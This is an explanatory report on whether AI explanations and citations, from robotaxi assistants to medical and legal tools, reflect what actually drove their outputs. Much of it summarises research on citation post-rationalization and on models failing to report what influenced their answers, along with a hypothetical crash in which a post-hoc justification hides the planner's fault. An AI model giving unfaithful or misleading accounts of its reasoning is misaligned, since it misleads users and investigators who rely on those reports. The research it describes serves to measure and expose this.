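Passengers in Waymo's Ojai can now talk to Google's Gemini assistant during the ride. Carscoops reported in July 2026 that the assistant can adjust the climate control, describe local landmarks and help riders learn a language. These tasks don't require access to the driving system. But riders will eventually ask why the car has stopped, and how useful the answer is depends on what information Waymo gives the assistant.

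An assistant with access to the planner's records could report what the planner had detected and which system had applied the brakes. Without those records, it could only guess at the cause from other information about the scene, even if it could search the traffic code.

Using one voice for everything could also lead passengers to connect unrelated things. If they judge driving by explanations, as the San Diego participants did, a mistake about a landmark might make them doubt the brakes, and a series of good answers about local history might make them believe a poor answer about a sudden stop. Designers could reduce this risk by having the assistant state whether an answer about the driving comes from the car's records or is an inference.

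### Testing retrieved explanations on passengers

Neither the San Diego videos nor the CW-Net tests included a retrieved law or driving scene. A direct test would show four groups of people the same rides. The first would get no explanation, the second a plain reason, the third the same text with the relevant law quoted beside it, and the fourth a CW-Net-style display. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of showing the source. Researchers would need another comparison, with the sources hidden, to find out whether retrieval also produces better explanations.

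The rides should come from two cars that behave identically at ordinary school-bus stops. The first car would stop for any bus the law covers, while the second would stop only when the red lights were in clear view. After watching a few stops, participants would see a bus with its lights half hidden behind a truck and predict whether the car would stop. If the quoted law made participants more likely to expect both cars to stop, it would have increased overreliance on the second.

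If each person in such a study made one prediction, and an explanation raised the share of correct predictions from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could feasibly do this online, but a study with safety drivers on a track would have to use far fewer people and have each of them make many predictions.

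## What can a professional checker establish from a cited justification?

A doctor, lawyer or crash investigator who checks an AI system's citations has training and time that most passengers lack, and sometimes access to the system's records. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), a paper on health misinformation, separates three questions about a source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. A list of links is often enough to answer only the first. A trained reader can usually answer all three from the text alone, but can't tell from the text alone whether the system used the source.

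### Audits in medicine and law

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. Their system, SourceCheckup, asks a model for an answer with sources, splits the answer into individual statements and downloads the sources. A second language model then judges whether the sources support each statement. The test covered about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources.

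Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

These two figures suggest that bad citations cluster. If unsupported statements were spread at random, an answer with five statements would have only a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being fully supported. More than half of the answers were fully supported, so unless most were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. A doctor who finds one bad citation in an answer should therefore check the rest of that answer more carefully.

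A language model did most of the judging, so its errors affect the results. In the 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4's source checks agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. If GPT-4 was wrong in every disagreement and equally likely to err in either direction, a true rate of 24% would be measured as 30%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size would not overturn the main finding, which doctors' independent assessments also supported.

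In the best-known legal audit, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal queries and scored the answers of commercial research tools by hand. The tools search collections of legal documents before answering, and their makers had advertised this as a way to eliminate false citations. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, according to the abstract of the 2024 preprint of the same title.

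Stanford's institute for human-centred AI found that two legal research tools, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research more than 34% of the time. All three still made fewer errors than general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

Unlike SourceCheckup's 30%, these figures count whole answers. According to infoDOCKET's summary (2024), an answer could fail by describing the law incorrectly or by being "misgrounded", meaning that it described the law correctly but cited a source that did not support it. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026), a medical study, defines a hallucination as any output that the source materials don't support, even if it is true. Anyone comparing two products by their published hallucination rates needs to know what each rate counts.

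The legal errors also differed in how hard they were to catch. Westlaw's tool attributed an invented statement to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which a lawyer could discover by reading the rules. Lexis+ AI applied an abortion-law standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer would need to know about the later case or search for it, because *Casey* itself supports the answer.

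Thomson Reuters, which makes Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a kind of legal research it was not designed for. That is a fair criticism of Ask Practical Law AI's score, but it does not explain Westlaw's, which was the worst of the three.

Both audits tested products from around 2024, so their rates are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the legal study because the study appears to describe older versions of the tools. The types of error are still worth checking for, but an assessor who needs a failure rate should measure it on the version in use.

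The lower the citation error rate an assessor wants to confirm, the more citations they must check. If 300 randomly chosen citations contain no errors, the assessor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 citations with no errors. An automated checker makes an audit of that size practical, as long as its own error rate is much lower than the rate being measured. A checker that is wrong 12% of the time isn't accurate enough to use alone, so experts would have to review at least the citations it flags and a sample of those it passes.

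### What an audit of sources misses

Splitting an answer into single claims makes it much easier for an expert to check. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) describes a system that does this and links each claim to the medical guidelines behind it. It also cites a randomized study in which clinicians trusted recommendations presented this way substantially more than recommendations with traditional explanations. More trust is good only if the clinicians also became better at rejecting wrong recommendations.

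The fact-checking takes place outside the model's internal reasoning, as acknowledged in the paper, so it can't detect post-rationalization. Neither can SourceCheckup or the legal audit. Testing for post-rationalization requires changing the sources and rerunning the model. An outside auditor of a commercial product usually can't do this because the company controls what the search returns.

A checker who audits an answer statement by statement can also miss what it leaves out. Every sentence about a drug may be well supported while the answer omits the one condition that makes the drug dangerous for this patient. A car's explanation, such as "Slowing for roadworks", may likewise be true and well sourced but omit that the car had failed to detect a worker standing in its lane.

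Doctors can often tolerate these limits because they mainly need to know whether the recommendation is right for the patient, whereas a crash investigator needs to know why the car acted as it did.

### What the recording rules require

An investigator reconstructing a crash needs to know what the car sensed, which software and traffic rules it was using, what path it planned and what it did. A safety assessor needs the same information across many drives to find faults that recur. A court may first need to know whether a person or the automated system was driving.

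*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires fully automated vehicles in certain uses, such as shuttles in a fixed area, to record 17 types of event. These include switching the system on or off, a detected collision, a system failure, the start of emergency operation and the start of a lane change. For each event, the vehicle must store the date, time, position, software version and "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate".

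That phrase is the closest the regulation's recording rules come to requiring a justification. They don't require it in natural language, so a fault code would presumably be enough. Ordinary braking is not on the list, so a car that stopped for a school bus and then drove on would not have to record the stop or the reason for it.

The table compares these duties with what a cited justification normally contains.

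| What the investigator asks | EU automated-driving record | Cited justification |
|---|---|---|
| Was the automated system on? | Yes | Not usually |
| What did the sensors detect? | Not required | Only what the text mentions |
| Which software was running? | Yes, for each recorded event | No |
| Which traffic rules was it using? | Not listed separately | The rule it cites, if it used it |
| What path did it plan? | Not required | Sometimes, in general terms |
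| What did it do? | Listed events only | A description in words |

Other records provide some of the missing information. Ordinary event data recorders store crash data such as speed and braking, but the UN rules for them, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the car's location and the date and time of the event. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for automated parking but left the recording duties for automated driving unchanged.

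The UN adopted broader rules in June 2026. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers need audited safety management systems, and they must monitor their vehicles after deployment and fit a data storage system for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the text as UN Regulation 185.

This data storage system should give investigators more information than the EU's list of events. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes time-stamped records of events such as the driving system reaching the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The storage system must also store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around the time of a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that a correction proposed in April 2026 would make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it.

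None of the items in these descriptions is a written reason for the car's action. Explanations in words enter the UN system mainly through the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a manufacturer makes to an approval authority to show that a type of vehicle is safe enough. The rules rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Because a safety case covers a type of vehicle, it doesn't explain why a particular car braked on a particular occasion.

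According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan has proposed more work on explainability as a basis for finding the root causes of failures, and this work could lead to amendments to Regulation 185. If regulators take this up, they will have to decide whether a readable explanation is enough or it must also reflect the process that controlled the car.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. Its logging and transparency duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars approved under the EU's vehicle regulations, although the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for automated vehicles. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions in uses such as hiring and credit, but this doesn't entitle a passenger to know why a car braked.

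*Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that a parallel UN text, the Global Technical Regulation, does not automatically change national law. Each participating country has to start its own adoption process and can decline to adopt the text. In the United States, companies already have to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to renew that requirement in a streamlined form. Those reports have included a written account of the crash, but the company supplies it afterwards, and it need not come from the driving system.

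Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while an authorised system is driving. Who is liable can therefore depend on when the system switched on or off. TRL, a British transport research company, compares the automated-driving recorder to an aircraft's "black box", which logs data that investigators can use to reconstruct events. Under UN guidance, drivers should also be able to see on the vehicle's display when the system was activated and deactivated, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. These times can help a driver prove whether the system was on, but they don't show why the car acted as it did.

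### A collision in which the log and the screen disagree

Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h hits a cyclist on a marked crossing. The passenger's screen shows "Braking for a cyclist. Drivers must give way to cyclists on this crossing", with a link to the local traffic code. The car's detailed log contains these entries, timed from the moment of impact.

| Seconds | Log entry |
|---|---|
| −1.4 | Object detected, type unknown |
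| −0.9 | Object classified as cyclist |
| −0.8 | Planned path: continue at 40 km/h |
| −0.6 | Separate emergency system applies full brakes |
| 0.0 | Collision at 23 km/h |
| +0.7 | Language model writes the justification |

An expert who checks the justification will find nothing wrong with it. There was a cyclist, the car did brake, and the rule is real, current and applicable. An investigator with only this text might conclude that the car was applying the rule but detected the cyclist too late, and recommend better sensors.

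The log points to a different fault. The car had classified the cyclist 0.9 seconds before the impact, but its planner still produced a plan to drive on. A separate system applied the brakes 0.3 seconds later, after the car had travelled another 3.3 metres. At the moment of classification, the car was about 8.6 metres from the point of impact and needed about 7.7 metres to stop at a deceleration of 8 m/s², so full braking then would have stopped it with almost a metre to spare. The planner needs repair, and better sensors might not have prevented the crash.

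The justification could not have caused the braking, because the language model wrote it after the collision. "Braking for a cyclist" is true of the emergency system, but it gives the impression that the car as a whole recognised the cyclist and applied the rule. In MIT and Motional's CW-Net test, a safety driver made a similar mistake, crediting the planner with stops that a backup system was making.

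When the log and the justification conflict, the investigator should generally give more weight to the log. Each log entry comes from the component it describes, at the time of the event, while the justification comes from a model that may have had no information about the planner. But the log can also be wrong. "Classified as cyclist" records the software's output, which may not match what was on the road. The planned path could come from a backup planner that was not controlling the car, and clocks in different components can be out of sync. The investigator can check some of this independently against the camera images and the crash recorder's speed data.

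The manufacturer's software also writes the log, and the manufacturer may be the party on trial. The EU regulation requires protection against manipulation, such as the deletion of data. This helps against later tampering, but it doesn't stop the manufacturer from designing the software to leave something out.

The legally required records might not reveal the disagreement. The EU rule would require the car to record the collision, its software version and any switch to emergency operation, but not the cyclist's classification or the planned path. Timestamps need to be accurate only to within one second, which is longer than the 0.3 seconds that matter here. The UN rule's camera images would show how long the cyclist was visible, but not the planned path. If a checker had only these records, the justification would be the most detailed account of the car's reasons, and nothing in them would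 contradict it.

The justification is still worth keeping because it can help an investigator find the relevant part of a very large log, and it shows what the company told the passenger. It is most useful when stored with the time it was written, the retrieved rule and its version, and the data the language model received. An investigator could then see at once that the justification was written after the crash, by a model with no access to the planner. DriveMCP similarly stores its explanations with its facts and safety calculations.

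### The case for explicit rules

Some developers argue that a car's reasons should come from explicit logic instead of a language model. *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving* (Larkin, 2026) describes a system that converts traffic law into machine-readable rules and continuously checks a vehicle's behaviour against them. The partners behind the system are Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier FORVIA HELLA, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, which Samsung owns.

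Both companies have a commercial interest in the argument, because Oxford Semantic Technologies makes RDFox, the project's reasoning engine, and Ignite develops software for carmakers. Ian Horrocks, a co-founder of Oxford Semantic Technologies, has also made the case publicly in a TechRadar opinion article, *Self-driving cars aren't the challenge* (Horrocks, 2026). According to its full headline, the challenge is proving how the cars think.

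The argument has merit regardless of who profits from it. A simplified rule for school buses might be

must_stop ← bus_ahead ∧ red_lights_flashing ∧ ¬divided_road

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If the car's perception system reports a bus ahead, flashing lights and an undivided road, the engine derives that the car must stop. It can also list the rule and the three facts it used. If an engineer deletes the rule, the engine no longer reaches the conclusion, unless another rule also supports it. A language model could write the same sentence from memory with or without the rule.

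An investigator can rerun the derivation with the recorded facts and get the same result every time. If the result is wrong, one of the facts or rules is false. Correcting a faulty rule also corrects every later decision that depends on it, whereas correcting one generated sentence may have no effect on the next.

Larkin's claim that the system can provide "deterministic evidence explaining why an autonomous vehicle made every decision" goes too far. Proof that a stop was lawful explains the stop only if the rules helped cause the car to stop. The derivation would explain the stop if, for example, the rule engine had blocked the planner's proposal to pass the bus. To support this claim, developers should therefore log the plans that the engine rejected and show that the car would otherwise have carried them out.

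Like a system that retrieves the law, a rule engine depends on accurate perception. If the cameras miss the flashing lights, the engine's neat proof that the car need not stop might even distract an investigator from the perception failure.

Critics of rule-based systems object mainly to the work of writing and maintaining the rules. Any two rules might conflict, so even the 310 provisions in the study by Jian and colleagues give 47,895 pairs to check. Software can quickly dismiss most pairs because the two rules apply in different situations, but someone has to decide which provision wins in the rest. Each amendment adds more work, and a company operating in many countries has to repeat the process for each one. Rules that depend on words such as "reasonable" or "safe" may be impossible to translate exactly into logic.

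Language models could reduce the cost by drafting the rules, but the models still need supervision. Mistakes like those Zin and colleagues found in GPT-4.1's translations would be unacceptable in a car, though experts could find them before deployment by testing each rule against known cases.

A company could get some of the benefit of formalising a traffic code by starting with the rules that matter most for safety and have the clearest conditions, such as those for red lights, school buses and level crossings. Where these rules apply, an investigator could get a reason that follows from a written rule. They would still have to reconstruct the car's other decisions from its logs.

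## How often is a cited source not the real basis of the answer?

Estimates of how often a cited source is not the real basis of an answer range from about 1% to 57%, largely because researchers count different kinds of failure. These researchers run the model themselves, so unlike most professional checkers, they can change what it reads and test whether it used the source it cites.

### Moving a few words

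The 57% comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, an earlier version of the paper that defined citation faithfulness. They wanted to find out whether a model chooses its citations by matching words. They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer questions from retrieved documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

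1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and paste it into a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered passage.

Adding "Emperor penguin" to the end of a passage about a football stadium doesn't make it a source on penguins. A model that cites passages for their facts should therefore ignore the added words.

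Command R+ often failed to do so. When the researchers planted the words in a random document, it cited that document in 116 of 936 cases, or 12%. The figure was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for other information.

The 57% figure is the highest result from three conditions designed to draw unfaithful citations from a single model. The researchers pasted the model's own words into other passages, which nobody does in ordinary use. The figure therefore measures how easily planted words can attract a citation, not how often everyday citations are unfaithful. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper on trustworthy AI, nevertheless applies it to citations in "current attributed RAG systems" in general.

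Command R+ can also attach several citations to one statement, so in some cases it may have cited the planted passage alongside the original source instead of replacing it. The published results don't separate these cases from full replacements.

### What happens without the planted words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with two important changes. They required every sentence to end with exactly one citation, so a passage with planted text could gain a citation only by taking it from another passage. They also added a control to measure how often the model cited the same passage with nothing planted in it.

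In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

To find out how much of the citing the planted words caused, Khan and Bhuyan subtract the control:

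attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is how often the model cites the altered passage, and the second is how often it cites the same passage without the planted words.

The control rate is zero by design when the model had retrieved the passage but not cited it for the copied sentence. Removing the planted words restores the original input exactly, and the researchers made the model always choose its most probable next word. The model therefore repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. The table shows how often the model did cite it after the words were planted.

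| Questions from | Citation moved to the planted passage | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The combined count for the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. The counts for all four datasets give a rate of 8.6%, but the paper reports a pooled rate of 10.7%. Because these don't match, the rates for each dataset are safer to use.

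RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences lowers the rate. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured on Wikipedia will apply to a traffic code.

The 14.0% on Natural Questions is also far below the 57% that Wallat and colleagues found with the same collection. They used a different model, shorter statements and looser citation rules. They also seem to have counted only cases where the copied statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63–70% of the time. This can't explain the whole gap, because their rate would still be at least 36% even if the model never cited the planted passage in the cases they left out.

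Some of the 57% could be random variation, since Wallat and colleagues did not report a rerun without planting. When GPT-5.4 answered twice from identical inputs in *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a particular source changed. A planting test on such a model needs a control that measures how often citations change when nothing is planted.

### The 55% and passages that already had a citation

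The control matters most when the answer already cites the planted passage for something else. The table's second and third columns count citations to that passage anywhere in the answer. The last column counts only citations attached to the sentence the researchers copied the words from.

| Questions from | Cited anywhere, with planting | Cited anywhere, no planting | Cited for the copied sentence, with planting |
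|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | 9 of 69 |
| QAMPARI | 97 of 123 | 123 of 123 | 16 of 123 |
| HAGRID | 50 of 61 | 61 of 61 | 12 of 61 |
| RAGTruth | 558 of 623 | 623 of 623 | 67 of 623 |

The model cited the passage at least once in 79–90% of cases when words were planted in it. It also cited the passage in every control case, because the researchers had chosen passages that the original answer already cited. Subtracting the control rate gives −10 to −21 percentage points, so the planted words, if anything, made the model less likely to cite these passages. Without the control, the 79–90% rate would look like severe post-rationalization.

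The stricter count in the last column does show an effect. The control had no such cases in three datasets and one in the fourth, leaving attributable rates of 11–20%. Only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate.

This leaves the original 55% in doubt. Wallat and colleagues' description of their method suggests that they counted citations only for the copied statement. If so, a control would probably remove little of the 55%. But the caption of their results figure describes cases where the model cited the altered document, without that restriction. If they counted citations anywhere in the answer, much of the 55% could be citations that were already there before the document was altered. The 55% shouldn't serve as an estimate of post-rationalization until someone rescores the answers with a control.

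The 12% for random documents is better supported. Khan and Bhuyan ran this control on every model they tested, and the models cited a passage from an unrelated question in only 17 of 7,625 cases when it contained no planted words.

### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model that gets better at finding answers also gets better at citing the passages it used. They studied three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained all three from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded outputs more likely. The reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was right, and not at all on the citations.

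The agents did no better than the model they came from. On Natural Questions, the planted words moved 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7% of the agents' citations, compared with 14.0% for the original model. R-Search was slightly worse on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth (5.9% against 2.9%).

The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 percentage points or more. A 7-point fall on Natural Questions would cut the rate in half, so the study does not firmly rule out a large improvement. For Search-R1, the 95% interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse. The study could therefore have missed a moderate improvement on the Wikipedia questions, although there is no sign of one across the agents.

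The researchers also turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same passages. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how the agents cite when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again.

### What a moved citation proves

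The Heath Ledger case shows that the model's second citation was bad, but the first may have been faithful. The model could have taken the answer from the passage about Ledger and cited that passage for that reason, then cited the second passage because the same phrase appeared there.

Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may cite the altered passage because it is following their prompt imperfectly. The prompt instructed it to answer using only the numbered passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the answer's words. The researchers have not checked the flagged answers by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

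The planted words may also change how the model produces its second answer. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes irrelevant additions don't affect where the model gets its answer, and that checking this assumption would require examining the model's internal states. If the model did use the planted words, a citation to them would be partly accurate.

A citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful either. A model could answer from parametric memory and then cite the passage with the most matching words. The passage about Ledger has many more matching words than the four planted in the cartoon summary, so such a model might keep citing it and pass the test.

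The best reply is that a moved citation undermines the citation's value as evidence, whatever the model did the first time. In the Ledger case, the answer and the original source stayed the same, and a few matching words were enough to move the citation. So the model would probably have cited the Ledger passage in the first run even if it hadn't used it, because that passage had the matching words. A citation is evidence of use only if a model is more likely to cite a passage it used than a similar one it didn't.

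This reply is convincing for the citations that moved, but it doesn't give a rate of post-rationalization. In the 52 cases from Natural Questions, it's possible that all of the original answers came from the cited passages, or that none did.

If a car's citations are sensitive to wording, it could apply the right section of the traffic code but cite a neighbouring one, because many provisions share phrases about drivers having to stop. An investigator who trusted the citation would then look for a fault in the wrong rule.

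### Changing the fact

Changing a fact in a retrieved passage tests more directly whether the answer came from that passage. Abbas and colleagues chose a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

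When researchers altered passages to date the first iPhone to 1967, one model answered 1967 and cited those passages. When they changed the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still gave the correct date, 1037, but cited passages that now gave a different date.

By this measure, six open models drew between 1.2% and 15.7% of their claims from memory. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest to 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than that but had the highest rate, 15.7%, so size isn't the only factor.

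The four largest models attached a citation to 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same share as for claims they took from the passages. The presence of a citation therefore gave readers almost no clue to where a claim came from.

The rates depend heavily on how far the new value is from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, so the smallest change is probably the best guide to ordinary use.

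Small mistakes in the editing can also inflate the results. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so the true year still appeared in headings such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. An engineer who edits a statute to test a car would also have to change every summary and heading that contains the old rule.

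Even a careful edit makes the passage conflict with the model's memory, while in normal use the two usually agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passage in 191 of these cases. This is encouraging for retrieval, since a model that can answer from memory often still follows its source. But it doesn't show whether the model relies on the passage, its memory, or both when they agree.

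Abbas and colleagues also tested whether automatic support checkers, which do the same job as the judging model in SourceCheckup, could tell which claims a model had made from memory. The checkers did about as well as guessing. The researchers consider this inherent to the problem, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

That explanation is sound for ordinary use, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The altered passages contradicted the claims made from memory, so a good checker should have noticed mismatched values such as 1037 and 1866. The checkers missed them, which shows that they were poor at comparing values.

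A method that compares the model's word probabilities with and without the passages did better, but not well enough to use. Even at its best setting, only 45% of the claims it flagged had come from memory, so the "model memory" label that Wallat and colleagues propose would be wrong more often than right if it relied on this method.

### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss traced the shallow cues behind citations by running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each short factual question in a set. One run included a document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the other included an unrelated document with the same sentence structure. The prompt instructed the model to cite the document only for information that came from it.

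They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. If copying a component's state from the run with the right document makes the model start citing in the other run, that component helps to produce citations. To measure this, they compared the model's raw scores for two possible next tokens after the answer, an opening bracket, which begins a citation, and a full stop. The effect of a patch is

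score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's. "Clean" refers to the run with the right document and "corrupted" to the run with the unrelated one. If the clean difference is 4, the corrupted difference is −2 and patching raises it to 1, then the patch has restored half of the preference for citing.

The decision to cite began when the model, early in its processing, linked "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. Both runs used the same question, but changing the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in it was enough to restore or remove the citation.

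Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the citing behaviour. Disrupting just one could remove more than 60% of it, while restoring one typically brought back only 10–30%. The model seems to cite only when several conditions hold at once.

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation, although signals from earlier layers did come together there just before the model decided whether to cite. That state should have had a stronger influence if the model cited a document because it had built its answer from it. They therefore conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering.

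Their attempts to change the model's behaviour support this, because they show that citing can increase or decrease while the answers stay nearly the same. When they strengthened the citing components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. Weakening some of the components removed 9 of 13 citations that should not have been there.

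The parallel process is still an inference, because the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers. They studied one small model with one document at a time, and their unrelated documents differed from the right ones in both the name and the fact. A more precise test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. If the model cited that document for "Kampala", the name alone would have been enough to prompt the citation.

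Name matching would help explain the planting results. The cartoon summary already shared "Batman" and "Joker" with the question, and the planted words added the name from the answer. But the evidence comes from different models, and nobody has used activation patching to trace a planted citation.

### Models from 2026

The planting and fact-changing tests used models from 2025 or earlier, the largest of which was Command R+. No one appears to have published an equivalent test of citations from a 2026 frontier model. Abbas and colleagues point out that closed models don't provide the word probabilities their detector needs. But the fact-changing test only requires a second answer, so anyone who can supply the passages in a prompt could run it.

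The nearest substitute uses facts that have changed since the model's training. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, including footballers' clubs and warnings on drug labels. The model's memory has the old value and the web has the new one, so the test needs no falsified passages. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, and six configurations of open models.

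Luna answered 93.5% of the open questions correctly with live web search, compared with 23.3% from memory alone in a separate check, so most of its correct answers must have depended on what it found. Across all the tasks, 2.6% of its responses had a citation that contradicted the answer. When all the models received the same fixed search results, this rate ranged from 1.0% for Luna to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B.

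Walters and colleagues call these citations unfaithful, but they count only contradictions. They would not count a case where a model answered from memory and cited a page that agreed with its answer. Post-rationalization like this could therefore be much more common than the low rates they report.

Their opening example shows how hard it is to identify the real source of an error. In August 2026, they asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an outdated article on PayPal's website. Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The article may have been the real basis of the answer, in which case the citation was accurate and the error came from the article.

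In 53.6% of the cases where Luna used live search, it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. When the search results were fixed, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers where the model opened a page and cited it. A link to a full statute may give the impression that the system has read all of it when it has read only two lines.

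Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and instructed them to end by naming any supplied information their answer depended on. They then removed the suggestion and asked each question four more times. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present but at most once in the four reruns without it.

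When a user's guess influenced the answer, Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged it in 10% of cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. GPT-5.5 also credited the guess in 23% of cases where removing it made no difference. Most of these errors are failures to mention a real influence, which is the opposite of citing a source that had none. The results show that current models are poor at reporting what shaped their answers, but models may treat retrieved documents differently from a user's guess.

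For search results, Zhou and colleagues report figures only for smaller open models. Without special training, Qwen3-8B said it had relied on a web search result in 94% of cases where the result had changed its answer and in 49% of cases where it had not. By the odds formula used for links, such a statement nearly doubles the odds that the search result mattered, so a reader could give it only a little weight.

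Even among good sources, GPT-5.4's choice of which to cite depends partly on formatting. Selvam and Ghosh took two web pages that supported the same fact and rewrote one of them, either as prose or with headings and lists, without changing its information. The version with headings and lists received about half a citation more per answer than the prose version, and the competing page lost almost none. They measured citations, not how much the model relied on each page, so the model may also have relied more on the structured page.

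Newer studies may use "faithfulness" to mean different things. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness, and concludes that frontier models answered mainly from their training. But the metric measures how much of the answer the cited text supports, so a model could also score low if it used the text and misread it.

### Images and remembered drives

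All of these results concern text. For images, the closest work seems to be on whether a model's explanation reflects the image. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) edits objects in a picture and examines whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the change, but it involves no retrieved source. *MCite-RL* (2026) covers cited images and describes citations that become "decoupled from the generated answer", but it does not report how often a correctly cited image played no part in the answer.

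Researchers have tested whether memory improves a system's driving. In *XMind* (2026), a language model drives with the help of records from earlier situations. It succeeded in 83.3% of runs with records from other kinds of scenario and in 90.0% with the same number of records from matching ones. This comparison is a reasonable causal test, and it suggests that the records' content affects how the car drives. The evidence is thin, though, because all the reported success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, so the gain may amount to two runs in 30.

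Xing and colleagues similarly judge their system's memory of past failures by a driving score, which rose from 91.0 to 92.3 with their best search method. Neither result shows whether a system's stated reason for an action came from a remembered scene.

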